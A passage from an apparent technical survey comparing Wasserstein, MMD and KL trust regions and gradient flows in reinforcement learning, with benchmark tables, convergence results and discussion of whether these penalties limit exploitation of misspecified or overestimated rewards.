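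The experiments covered six standard tasks, with ten runs for each. The baselines were three standard policy-gradient methods (TRPO, PPO and A2C) and three earlier transport methods: WPO, by Song and colleagues; BGPG, by Pacchiano and colleagues; and WNPG, introduced in *Efficient Wasserstein Natural Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2020). The table gives average scores over the last 10% of training episodes.

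| Task | OT-TRPO | TRPO | PPO | Best earlier transport method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | −14 | −568 | −5,001 | −23 (WPO) |
| Taxi | 3 | −51 | −200 | −65 (WPO) |
| MountainCar | 88 | 75 | −8 | 90 (BGPG) |
| Hopper | 2,939 | 3,130 | 1,388 | 1,998 (WNPG) |
| Swimmer | 359 | 239 | 219 | 40 (WNPG) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,818 | 2,561 | 5,078 | 1,309 (BGPG) |

OT-TRPO scored highest on three of the six tasks. On the three simulated robots, it took longer to train than TRPO but much less time than BGPG or WNPG. The policy was trained on the same task reward used to score it, so these results measure training performance and do not test the method under a misspecified reward.

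They also provide little evidence about geometry in the two discrete tasks, CliffWalking and Taxi. The transport cost between any two different actions is 1 in these tasks, so the transport distance equals total variation. The gap between OT-TRPO and WPO comes from probability splitting, which Terpin and colleagues describe as the only difference between the two algorithms in discrete tasks. They found that WPO violated its trust region in 72% of updates on Taxi.

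A separate test on Taxi did vary the geometry. The agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and drops them off, and a drop-off in the wrong place incurs a large penalty. Slightly lowering the transport cost of moving probability from driving to the passenger actions sped up learning a little. Lowering it a lot led to many illegal drop-offs, and raising it a lot left the agent unable to complete the task consistently. A designer could use such a cost to discourage an action that might be an exploit. In a trust region, however, a higher cost only increases the number of updates needed to reach the action, with five times the cost requiring five times as many updates.

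In another test, the trust region did not prevent a large drop in performance, possibly caused by errors in the training signal. When Terpin and colleagues replaced their usual advantage estimates with a neural network's predictions, the Hopper score fell from 2,939 to between 305 and 497. They suspect that the method is sensitive to biased value estimates near the policy's mean action, but the test doesn't separate the effect of bias from the instability of training two networks together.

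### Wasserstein and Sinkhorn policy optimisation

Song and colleagues developed two methods for finite action sets, Wasserstein policy optimisation (WPO) and Sinkhorn policy optimisation (SPO). WPO uses the update derived earlier without entropic smoothing, and SPO uses the one with it. In most experiments, they computed the best $\beta$ until it stabilised, then let it decay in proportion to $1/\log k$ at update $k$. On Taxi, this schedule cut the average running time from 1,224 to 648 seconds.

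With exact advantages, a WPO update never lowers the return, whatever the value of $\beta$. If each advantage estimate can be wrong by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens by $2\eta/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor. For $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.99$, the return could drop by up to 2 per update. SPO has the same guarantee only in the limit of no smoothing.

Song and colleagues also prove that WPO converges when states and actions are finite. Let $g_k$ be the largest shortfall from the best achievable return, over all starting states, after $k$ updates. Then

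$$g_{k+1}\le\lambda\,g_k+\beta_k\,d_{\max},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between two actions. With $\lambda=0.9$, $d_{\max}=1$ and a constant $\beta$ of 0.1, the shortfall eventually drops to at most about 1. If $\beta_k$ shrinks to zero, so does the shortfall. SPO has a similar result. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient*, point out that this proof requires a vanishing penalty, and that Terpin and colleagues left the convergence of OT-TRPO to future work.

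"Best achievable" refers to the reward used in training. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the theorem implies that WPO converges to the proxy's optimum even if the true reward there is very low. The guarantee of steady improvement also applies only to the proxy.

Song and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, with five runs for each discrete-action task and ten for each of the five simulated robots with continuous actions (the last five rows below). The scores are again the environment's own reward, averaged over the last 10% of training episodes.

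| Task | WPO | SPO | TRPO | PPO | BGPG | WNPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | −45 | −87 | −202 | −381 | – | – |
| Chain | 3,549 | 3,432 | 3,522 | 3,506 | – | – |
| CliffWalking | −35 | −25 | −159 | −3,290 | – | – |
| CartPole | 388 | 370 | 297 | 193 | – | – |
| Acrobot | −162 | −185 | −248 | −103 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 2,050 | 1,750 | 1,158 | 1,628 | 1,697 | 1,832 |
| Hopper | 3,208 | 2,834 | 2,035 | 2,321 | 1,982 | 2,361 |
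| Walker2d | 3,739 | 3,489 | 2,535 | 3,290 | 2,775 | 3,059 |
| Ant | 1,863 | 1,780 | 21 | 1,487 | 1,622 | 1,587 |
| Humanoid | 965 | 914 | 725 | 632 | 797 | 820 |

WPO or SPO had the highest average on every task except Acrobot, though the differences on Chain were well within one standard deviation. SPO typically learned faster than WPO but ended lower, except on CliffWalking.

Several things besides the distance could explain these results. In Chain, CliffWalking, CartPole and Acrobot, any two different actions are at distance 1, so the comparison is again between total variation and KL. In the simulated robot tasks, WPO and SPO used a network that can represent action distributions of almost any shape, which may have helped regardless of the trust region.

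The baselines' scores also vary widely between papers. TRPO scored $-202$ on Taxi in Song and colleagues' runs but $-51$ in Terpin and colleagues' runs, where it beat WPO. PPO scored 1,628 on HalfCheetah in the former and 5,078 in the latter. The papers used different versions of some tasks and may have measured training length differently, but gaps this large make it hard to attribute WPO's lead to the transport distance.

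A cleaner comparison used the WPO framework with either a Wasserstein or a KL constraint and varied the number of samples used for each advantage estimate. On Chain, KL did slightly better with 1,000 samples, and Wasserstein did better with 250 or 100. The results on the locomotion tasks were similar. Song and colleagues attribute this to the Wasserstein update's threshold, described earlier.

This robustness to noise may not extend to reward errors. Sampling noise makes different actions look better in different batches, so ignoring small differences filters much of it out. A reward error makes the same actions look better in every batch, so collecting more samples doesn't remove it.

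### Trust regions over behaviour

BGPG, a method from Pacchiano and colleagues, compares policies by their behaviour over whole trajectories, using the behavioural embeddings described earlier. As Moskovitz and colleagues present it, the algorithm maximises the usual policy-gradient objective minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}W_2(q_k,q)$, where $q_k$ and $q$ are the distributions of embedded trajectories under the previous and the new policy. BGPG allows large updates between policies that behave alike, even when the KL divergence between them is large.

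BGPG estimates the distance iteratively, using the dual of the smoothed transport problem. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that this works well when the distance changes slowly between updates, and that a large $\beta$ ensures this but also slows training.

Their own method, WNPG, avoids computing the full distance. For a small change $u$ in the policy's parameters $\theta$, the squared distance between the old and new behaviour distributions is approximately quadratic:

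$$W_2^2(q_\theta,q_{\theta+u})\approx u^\top G\,u.$$

The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each direction in parameter space changes behaviour. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient of the objective, the Wasserstein natural gradient is $G^{-1}g$, the $u$ that maximises $2g^\top u-u^\top Gu$. For example, if $g$ is $(1,1)$ and $G$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the natural gradient is $(1,\,0.01)$, so the parameter with the stronger effect on behaviour changes much less. WNPG approximates $G$ with about ten basis functions, which avoids storing or inverting the full matrix. It multiplies the natural gradient by a fixed learning rate and sets no hard limit on the distance covered.

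Moskovitz and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated control tasks with five random seeds. The table gives the average final return under each task's own reward.

| Task | WNPG with BGPG's penalty | WNPG | BGPG | PPO | No trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 740 | 683 | 653 | 516 | 530 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,818 | 1,655 | 1,669 | 1,413 | 1,334 |
| Ant | 2,073 | 1,844 | 1,736 | 1,627 | 1,567 |
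| Reacher | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −6.5 |
| DoublePendulum | 7,255 | 6,741 | 6,526 | 4,401 | 3,965 |
| Hopper | 2,440 | 2,235 | 1,934 | 1,890 | 1,817 |

The combination had the highest average on all six tasks, and BGPG beat PPO on each of them. But in Terpin and colleagues' runs, TRPO scored well above both BGPG and WNPG on all three simulated robots. The advantage of behavioural distances over KL therefore also depends on the implementation and the KL baseline.

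### Deceptive and misspecified rewards

Moskovitz and colleagues also used a task with a "deceptive" reward, which Pacchiano and colleagues had introduced. An agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from a goal, and a wall blocks the direct route. A simple learner gets stuck at the wall, a local maximum, because any way round it first leads away from the goal. The reward is correctly specified despite its name, since an agent that reaches the goal earns the most reward and does what the designer wants. The transport term helped agents get round the wall by rewarding new behaviour for being far from earlier behaviour, whereas a safeguard against exploits would penalise that distance.

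None of the experiments by Terpin, Song, Moskovitz and their colleagues uses a deliberately wrong reward. The experiments support claims about final performance, learning speed and tolerance of noisy estimates, but they do not show whether a Wasserstein trust region reduces exploitation.

A future test would also have to distinguish a safer method from a slower one. In the left–right example, a policy with a radius of 0.01 still goes left half the time after 50 updates, while one with a radius of 0.02 goes right every time. If going right is the exploit, the tighter radius looks safer at that point, but after 100 updates the two policies are identical. Comparing true rewards at equal proxy reward, rather than after an equal number of updates, would avoid this mistake.

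## Control experiments: Wasserstein gradient flows

Penalizing the squared $W_2$ distance from the previous policy lets the policy keep shifting at every update as long as the reward keeps increasing. A Wasserstein gradient flow is the limit of this process as the updates become smaller and more frequent. It treats a policy as a distribution over actions and moves each action in the direction that increases its estimated value.

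The estimate comes from a neural network called the critic. Its output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. (The critics described earlier estimate a transport distance instead.) When training uses a proxy reward, $Q$ estimates proxy return.

### How the flow moves actions

In a fixed state, a step of size $\eta$ replaces each sampled action $a$ with $a+\eta\nabla_aQ(a)$. Many methods also add an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, which rewards the policy for staying spread out. Its effect on the samples is to add normal noise with variance $2\tau\eta$ to each action. As $\eta$ shrinks, the policy's density $\pi$ follows the continuity equation with an added diffusion term:

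$$\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial t}=-\nabla_a\cdot\big(\pi\,\nabla_aQ\big)+\tau\,\Delta_a\pi.$$

The first term moves probability along the slope of $Q$, so the density falls wherever more probability flows out than in. The second term spreads probability from denser regions into less dense ones.

The JKO step, named after Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, approximates the same flow by choosing the whole next policy at once:

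$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]+\tau H(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}W_2^2(\pi,\pi_k)\Big\},$$

where $H$ is the entropy. This is a squared transport penalty with coefficient $\beta=1/(2\eta)$, measured from the previous policy.

Suppose $Q(a)=-a^2/2$, so the best action is 0, and the policy is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The slope at $a$ is $-a$. With $\eta=0.1$, an action at 2 moves to 1.8 and an action at $-1$ moves to $-0.9$. The mean and standard deviation both drop to 0.9. With $\tau=0.5$, the noise then raises the variance from 0.81 to 0.91. The JKO step instead gives a mean of 0.909 and a variance of 0.915 because it uses the slope at the destination. After many repetitions, the mean approaches 0 under both schemes. The variance settles at 0.526 with the sample updates and at exactly 0.5 with JKO, which is the variance of the density proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$.

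The ordinary policy gradient, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q(a)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)]$, where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, makes high-value sampled actions more likely relative to the others without moving the actions themselves. Computing it requires the value $Q(a)$ of each sampled action but not the slope of $Q$ there.

*Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (Pfau, Davies and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normal distributions, the Wasserstein gradient flow and the policy gradient have the same expected update, and their samples differ only in how noisy they are. If $Q(a)=a$ and the policy is standard normal, every sample in the flow moves the mean by 1 (times the step size). The policy gradient's samples equal $a^2$, which also averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.4. An experiment with normal policies can therefore show the benefit of less noisy updates, but the transport geometry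 doesn't change their average direction.

The difference becomes visible for other distributions. Pfau and colleagues simulated a policy that mixes two normal distributions, with $Q(a)=a^2-a^4/100$, which peaks at about $-7.1$ and $7.1$. The flow converged faster than the policy gradient and found both peaks when the components started symmetrically.

### Moving particles with JKO steps

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018) brought the JKO step to deep reinforcement learning in *Policy Optimization as Wasserstein Gradient Flows*. Their target in each state is the density proportional to $e^Q$, and each update minimises the KL divergence from the policy to this target plus $W_2^2(\pi,\pi_k)/(2\eta)$. They approximate distributions with samples called particles. A kernel formula moves each particle along a weighted average of the slopes at nearby particles and keeps the particles apart.

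Their transport term is only a rough approximation of $W_2$. They smooth the transport problem with entropy, as in the Sinkhorn algorithm, and then treat the row and column factors as constants. By their formula, a previous particle at distance $u$ pulls on a new one with a force proportional to

$$u\Big(\frac{u^2}{\ell}-1\Big)e^{-u^2/\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the smoothing weight. With $\ell=1$, this is a push of 0.29 at distance 0.5, a pull of 0.20 at distance 1.5 and a pull of only 0.003 at distance 3. The exact squared distance would pull harder the further the particle had gone. Zhang and colleagues set $\ell$ from the median distance between particles, so the weakness mainly concerns a particle that travels much further than the rest.

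In one group of experiments, the particles are the weights of 16 policy networks. The baseline, Stein variational policy gradient, uses the same kind of kernel update without the transport term, so this comparison comes closest to isolating that term's effect. Over five runs on each of three tasks (two versions of balancing a pole on a cart, and a double pendulum), the transport version learned faster and reached a higher average reward. But these experiments measure distances between network weights, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of measuring distances between actions.

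The other group applies the flow to actions, on four simulated robots. The table lists the highest average return for their strongest variant and three baselines, followed in brackets by the number of episodes needed to reach a fixed threshold. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds an entropy bonus to the reward, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) follows the critic's gradient at a single action per state.

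| Task (threshold) | Flow | SAC | TRPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (100) | 182 (76) | 181 (112) | 111 (433) | 50 (never) |
| Walker (3,000) | 4,979 (2,289) | 4,255 (2,388) | 3,498 (3,020) | 2,138 (never) |
| Hopper (2,000) | 3,249 (678) | 3,147 (736) | 2,604 (1,749) | 1,317 (never) |
| Humanoid (2,000) | 3,078 (18,740) | 2,213 (26,476) | 5,411 (32,261) | 2,231 (34,652) |

The flow reached every threshold first, but TRPO's best return on Humanoid was much higher. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs these figures come from. The comparison with SAC also changes both the training method and the type of policy, because the flow's policy was a network with random weights and SAC's was a mixture of four normal distributions.

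Another experiment varied the weight of the transport term on Swimmer, with five runs per setting. A moderate weight made learning steadier and raised the final reward, but a large weight restricted the updates too much, which lowered the final reward.

### Wasserstein Policy Optimization

Pfau and colleagues' method shares its name with Song and colleagues' trust-region algorithm but works differently. The exact flow would soon leave the family of distributions that a policy network can represent. At each step they therefore pick the parameter change that best reproduces the flow, which gives the update

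$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big].$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how much changing each parameter changes the policy, in KL divergence. It appears because the approximation that "best reproduces" the flow is the one with the smallest KL divergence between the two, so even the derivation does not rely on Wasserstein distance alone.

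Inverting $F$ for a large network is impractical, so Pfau and colleagues restrict the policy to independent normal distributions and rescale the gradients by the variances of those distributions. They also penalise the KL divergence between the current policy and a recent copy. Without this penalty, the policy collapsed onto a single action too early and failed to learn, especially on a nuclear-fusion task. Penalising changes in the variance improved stability, while penalising changes in the mean mostly slowed learning. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that a Wasserstein penalty would be mathematically more consistent and leave it to future work.

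The 2026 survey by Zhu and colleagues cites this method alongside Song's and Pacchiano's in its discussion of how far a policy drifts between iterations. In practice, a KL penalty limits the drift, so the results are not evidence that a Wasserstein distance keeps policies close to one another.

The main experiment covered 49 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates bodies and machines, with ten random seeds and one set of hyperparameters per algorithm. The baselines were DDPG, SAC and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which pulls the policy toward actions weighted by the exponential of their value. The flow's learning curves were close to MPO's on nearly all tasks. On difficult humanoid tasks, SAC and DDPG did not learn at all, while the flow made progress on every one. On the simulated dog tasks, the flow often took longer than other methods to reach about the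 same reward.

In a second experiment, run with five seeds, one agent had to make several humanoids stand up at once. The flow's lead in early learning grew as the number of humanoids rose from one to five and the action dimensions from 21 to 105. Final performance was similar for all methods. The growing early lead fits the idea that slopes are more informative than single values when actions have many dimensions, although DDPG and SAC also use slopes and started learning later.

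The fusion task has 19 action dimensions, which control the magnetic coils of a simulated reactor. The flow scored about the same as MPO on the original task and slightly higher on a version that demanded greater precision. Both algorithms used the same hard limit on KL divergence. The flow's policy became nearly deterministic during training, while MPO's kept roughly the same spread.

Pfau and colleagues show that, for a normal policy whose samples are the mean plus scaled noise, their Wasserstein update is the same as the gradient SAC builds on. Its advantage over SAC must therefore come from other differences, such as the KL penalty, the entropy bonus or the way the critic learns. The comparison with MPO is better controlled, since giving MPO the flow's settings barely changed MPO's results. The flow mostly matched MPO.

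### Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient

*Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (WPPG), by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, removes KL from the update. The policy is a network $g$ that turns a state and a random input $z$ into an action. Each update looks for the network that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[Q\big(s,g(s,z)\big)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\big\|g(s,z)-g_{\text{old}}(s,z)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The agent then adds normal noise with variance $2\tau\eta$ to its actions, which replaces the entropy term. Pairing the old and new actions that come from the same $z$ is one way to transport the old policy to the new one, so the penalty is at least as large as the one based on the exact $W_2^2$. The method never needs the probability of an action, so it works with implicit policies, which are networks whose output distribution has no known formula.

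Zhu and colleagues tested a Gaussian and an implicit version on six simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Reacher, Swimmer and Humanoid) with ten seeds each. The baselines were PPO, SAC and the method of Pfau and colleagues. The main results are again learning curves. The Gaussian version performed about as well as SAC, which also used a Gaussian policy. The implicit version beat all baselines on nearly every task.

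The gain thus appeared when the policy became more flexible. The experiment does not isolate the contribution of transport, because it includes no KL-based method with an equally flexible policy. SAC also ran without its usual automatic tuning of the entropy weight, to make it comparable with WPPG, which uses a fixed weight.

In these runs, Pfau and colleagues' method was unstable on Humanoid and Swimmer and failed to learn Reacher. These results do not show that a Wasserstein penalty is better than a KL penalty, because the methods also used different critics. WPPG trained two critics and used the lower estimate, while Pfau and colleagues' method kept its original critic.

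### Convergence to the best proxy policy

Zhang and colleagues' convergence argument assumes a fixed target $e^Q$, but $Q$ changes whenever the policy does. The WPPG paper handles this for the JKO step with an entropy bonus. It assumes bounded rewards and actions, and an inequality that bounds $W_2^2$ by a multiple of the KL divergence. With a suitable step size, each update multiplies a combined measure of the shortfall in return and the distance to the best policy by the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, this measure halves about every 69 updates. An imperfect critic adds an error that depends on its largest bias and its largest slope error but does not build up over time.

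The practical algorithms move samples and add noise, which is not quite a JKO step. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence for that kind of update and for the continuous flow. Their assumptions are:

- The reward is bounded, and the objective includes an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ and a penalty of $\tfrac{b}{2}\|a\|^2$ on large actions.
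- The reward and the transition probabilities change smoothly with the action, and so do their slopes.
- The initial policy has a bounded KL divergence from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau/b$.
- The critic is exact.

The objective need not be concave in the policy, so a local optimum might seem possible. The proof rules this out by looking at the states where the shortfall is close to its largest value over all states. It shows that the gradient there can be small only if that largest shortfall is itself small. If training starts from the normal distribution just mentioned, the largest shortfall over all states falls at least as fast as $e^{-\rho t}$, where

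$$\rho\;\ge\;2b(1-\lambda)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\Delta}{\tau(1-\lambda)}\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the discount factor and $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. For $b=\tau=\Delta=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the guaranteed rate is about $9\times10^{-6}$, so the shortfall might take about 76,000 units of time to halve. At $\lambda=0.99$, the guaranteed rate is below $10^{-45}$. These are worst-case figures, and the paper also proves faster rates near the optimum. With a constant step size, the sample-based update ends up with an error at most proportional to the step size.

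As in Song and colleagues' convergence theorem, the shortfall is measured in the training reward, so with a flawed proxy the policy approaches the proxy's optimum, including any exploits. The entropy bonus also removes an accidental protection. Without noise and with small steps, an action only climbs the proxy, so it can't cross a dip to reach an exploit. The entropy bonus adds diffusion, which carries some actions across. Suppose a one-step task has two equally wide peaks, one at a good action and one at an exploit that scores 0.5 higher after the penalty on large actions. With $\tau=0.1$, the exploit ends up $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the good action, wherever the policy started.

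The objective alone determines this endpoint, and the Wasserstein geometry affects only the path to it. Zhu, Gao and Li note that their entropy bonus and action penalty together amount to a KL penalty relative to the normal distribution above. That reference is the same in every state and favours small actions, regardless of what a trusted controller would do. A designer who wants to keep the policy close to a trusted one has to build this into the objective, for example by using the trusted policy as the reference instead. In a one-step problem, the flow would then converge to the tilted policy derived earlier for the KL penalty.

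### When the critic's slope is wrong

A critic can estimate values accurately and still have badly wrong slopes. Suppose its error at action $a$ is $0.01\sin(100a)$. The value is never off by more than 0.01, but the slope is off by as much as 1, enough to reverse the direction in which an action moves.

A broad policy averages out such ripples. For a normal policy with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average slope error is smaller than the largest one by a factor of at least $e^{(100\sigma)^2/2}$. The error practically vanishes at $\sigma=0.1$, but up to 61% of it remains at $\sigma=0.01$. Averaging therefore protects less as a policy becomes deterministic, as Pfau and colleagues' policy did on the fusion task. Averaging also doesn't help against wide errors, where the critic overrates a whole region the agent has rarely visited. The slope then points into that region from all sides, and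 the flow carries actions there.

If the agent keeps collecting data, it tries the actions whose value the critic misestimated, and the rewards it observes can correct the critic's estimates. With a fixed dataset, this correction doesn't happen. As with trust regions, neither setup corrects an error in the reward itself.

The experiments provide some indirect evidence about critic errors. Pfau and colleagues worried that steep slopes in $Q$ could make training unstable, so they tried taking the cube root of each coordinate of the slope, which turns 1,000 into 10. In optimal transport, this corresponds to a ground cost that grows with the fourth power of distance. Over three seeds, the cube root seemed to help on the dog tasks and perhaps hurt on the difficult humanoid tasks. It limits how fast an action moves toward a false peak in $Q$, but the action still moves toward the peak because each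 coordinate of the slope keeps its sign.

Pfau and colleagues' Control Suite runs also made the critic more optimistic, because its training target used the highest estimate among several sampled actions. If 30 actions have the same true value and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is on average 0.2 too high. They chose this rule because it worked well on the hardest tasks, but used the average on the fusion task because it performed much better there. They report returns but not the size of the critic's errors, so the results don't show whether actions moved into regions the critic overrated.

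WPPG's use of the lower of two critics' values, for both the training targets and the slopes, has the opposite effect. An action gets a high value only if both critics assign it one, which guards against errors made by only one critic. However, both critics learn from the same reward, so both can assign a high value to an exploit. The benchmark comparisons in all three papers cannot reveal that kind of failure because they score methods by their return on the training reward.

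## Offline reinforcement learning: Wasserstein, MMD and KL compared

An agent in offline reinforcement learning never collects new data, so it cannot correct a critic that overestimates the value of actions missing from the log. A policy that maximises the critic's estimates tends to choose those actions. The usual remedy is to penalise the learned policy's distance from the reference policy $\pi_0$, which here is the behaviour policy that produced the log.

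### The learned value as a proxy

The critic's value $Q(s,a)$ is the proxy here, and an exploit is an action whose $Q$-value is far above the return it leads to. Researchers train the policy on $Q$ and then run it in the simulator to measure the true return. If a penalty raises that return, it may do so by keeping the policy away from actions whose value the critic overestimates.

Overestimates also spread to earlier states, because the critic learns $Q(s,a)$ from the target $r+\lambda Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the policy would take in the next state $s'$. If $Q(s',a')$ is 10 too high and the discount factor $\lambda$ is 0.99, the target for $Q(s,a)$ is 9.9 too high.

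*BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) lists scores on D4RL, a public collection of logs where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On three datasets from a medium-quality policy, SAC trained on these logs without any penalty scored −4.3 (HalfCheetah), 0.9 (Walker2d) and 0.8 (Hopper). Cloning the logged actions scored 36.1, 6.6 and 29.0, and the paper's own penalised method scored 48.2, 77.6 and 39.1.

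A distance penalty is better suited to the critic's errors than to those of a misspecified reward, which can be wrong even about the logged actions. The critic has trained on those actions, so its error tends to be small there and to grow with distance from them.

### BEAR and support matching

BEAR (Kumar and colleagues, 2019) penalises MMD. According to Wu and colleagues, the argument for it is that the policy should stay within the behaviour policy's support but need not copy its probabilities. If the log contains good and bad actions for the same state, the policy should be free to drop the bad ones.

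Suppose the behaviour policy spreads its actions evenly between −1 and 1. A policy that spreads them evenly over only a hundredth of that range has a KL divergence from it of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and the divergence grows without limit as the policy narrows further. MMD stays finite even for a policy that always picks the same action. With the kernel $e^{-|a-a'|/10}$, the squared MMD is 0.033 if that action is 0.

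However, MMD does not show where the support ends. The squared MMD is 0.124 for a policy that always picks 1, at the edge of the support, and 0.142 for one that always picks 1.1, outside it. The penalty rises far more from the middle of the support to the edge than from the edge to 1.1.

BEAR sets a limit on MMD and adjusts the penalty weight during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with its recommended limit, the weight kept rising, which implies the policy almost never stayed within the limit. In practice, BEAR was training with a large penalty. A fixed weight was simpler and performed slightly better.

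### Four penalties in one framework

Wu and colleagues built a common framework, behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC), in which they could change one design choice at a time. For each of four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), they partly trained a policy and used it to collect five datasets of one million transitions each. One dataset had no added noise, and the other four mixed in random actions or Gaussian noise at different levels.

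They compared four penalties:

- **MMD**, estimated from samples of the trained policy and a cloned policy, a model fitted to imitate the log.
- **KL in its primal form**, which uses the cloned policy's probabilities.
- **KL in its dual form**, which trains a test function to tell the policy's actions from the logged ones and needs no cloned policy.
- **Wasserstein ($W_1$) in its dual form**, which also trains a test function, with a penalty on steep slopes.

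Each penalty $D$ can enter training in two ways. With policy regularisation, the policy maximises $Q$ minus $\beta D$ in the current state, and the critic learns as usual. With a value penalty, the critic's target includes the penalty as well:

$$r+\lambda\Big(Q(s',a')-\beta D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\pi_0(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big).$$

The value then includes the policy's future penalties, so the policy also avoids states where it would have to depart from the logged behavior. If $\beta D$ is 0.1 at every step and $\lambda$ is 0.99, the future penalties add up to about 10. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases, with every choice of $D$, but was slightly more sensitive to its settings.

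For each variant and robot, Wu and colleagues tried six learning rates and five penalty weights and kept the combination with the best average return across the five datasets. They then averaged the results over five random seeds. After this tuning, no penalty was consistently better or worse than the others, and all clearly beat the partly trained policy. Two further divergences designed to match supports gave no clear benefit. Unpenalised SAC worked only on HalfCheetah, and cloning never beat the partly trained policy.

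Wu and colleagues suspect that the noise in their data varied the states more than the actions within each state. Support matching would then help little, because each state has only one cluster of logged actions. They expect the choice of divergence to matter more in other settings, such as problems with few states.

The shape of the policies probably contributed too. The trained policy was a normal distribution squashed into the permitted range, and at moderate settings such a distribution has a single main peak. If the logged actions also form one cluster, all four penalties grow as the policy's mean moves away from that cluster. Tuning the weight then removes most of the difference in scale between them.

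The result is hard to carry over to a misspecified reward because the tuning used the true return. Wu and colleagues checked whether the learned $Q$-values could guide the tuning instead, but found them a poor indicator of performance even when they stayed within a reasonable range. A developer without a simulator would have to set $\beta$ some other way. The dual forms, including Wasserstein, were more sensitive to their settings than MMD and primal KL, so a poor choice would probably hurt them more. Wu and colleagues also report that KL looked worse than MMD when they reused MMD's best settings for it, but the difference disappeared when they tuned each penalty separately.

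### An action between two peaks

The penalties give different results when the log contains two different good actions for the same state. Suppose a robot approaches a pillar. In the log, it steers left (−1) 49.5% of the time, steers right (+1) 49.5% of the time, and goes straight ahead (0) and crashes the remaining 1% of the time. The table compares two policies, each of which always takes a single action. "Width" is $h$ in the Gaussian kernel $e^{-d^2/2h^2}$ and the Laplacian kernel $e^{-d/h}$, where $d$ is the distance between two actions.

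| Penalty | Always straight | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 4.61 | 0.70 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, width 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.50 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, width 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Squared MMD, Laplacian kernel, width 10 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| $W_1$ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Squared $W_2$ | 0.99 | 1.99 |

KL heavily penalises going straight, which causes the crash, because that action is rare in the log. $W_1$ hardly distinguishes going straight from the safe right turn, since going straight is 1 away from nearly all the logged actions, while turning right is 0 away from half of them and 2 away from the other half. Squared $W_2$ gives long distances more weight, so it penalises the crash only half as much as the safe turn.

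MMD's ranking of the actions depends on the kernel. Under the wide Gaussian kernel, going straight has a similarity of 0.88 to each turn. Going right has a similarity of 1 to itself but only 0.61 to going left, so on average it is less similar to the logged actions than going straight is. The narrow Gaussian kernel treats all three actions as nearly unrelated, which reverses the order. A Laplacian kernel drops off steeply at short distances, so going straight never scores much better than the two turns, but the difference between their scores is tiny when the kernel is wide.

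Suppose the critic wrongly rates going straight 0.5 above turning right. With a KL penalty, the policy still turns right for any $\beta$ above 0.13. With an MMD penalty using the wide Laplacian kernel, $\beta$ must be at least about 71. With $W_1$, squared $W_2$ or MMD using the wide Gaussian kernel, no value of $\beta$ keeps the policy turning right, because the penalty is lower for going straight.

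A policy that turned left half the time and right half the time would receive almost no penalty under any of these distances. The problem arises when the policy can have only one peak.

The midpoint is sometimes a good action. In their survey, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a log in which a robot arm moves forward by 4 or 5 cm. A move of 4.5 cm is a reasonable interpolation, and a transport penalty rightly treats it as closer to the log than a move of 1 cm backwards. They add that a low transport cost does not show that an action is safe or valuable.

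### BRAC+ and the failure of MMD

Zhang and colleagues define an acceptable policy as one whose actions have, on average, a high probability density under the behaviour policy. They argue against MMD because it can favour actions in the gap between two peaks of the behaviour policy. In their example, the peaks are at −2 and 2, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and the MMD minimum is near 0 under a Laplacian kernel. An exact calculation with that kernel puts the minimum near the larger peak instead, so the example fits a wide Gaussian kernel better. With either kernel, however, MMD can penalise actions in the gap very little.

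The BRAC+ method penalises an upper bound on KL. It fits the behaviour policy with a variational autoencoder, a model that generates actions from a hidden random variable. Given the hidden variable, each action distribution is normal, so most of the bound has a closed-form expression, and estimating the bound takes fewer samples than estimating KL directly.

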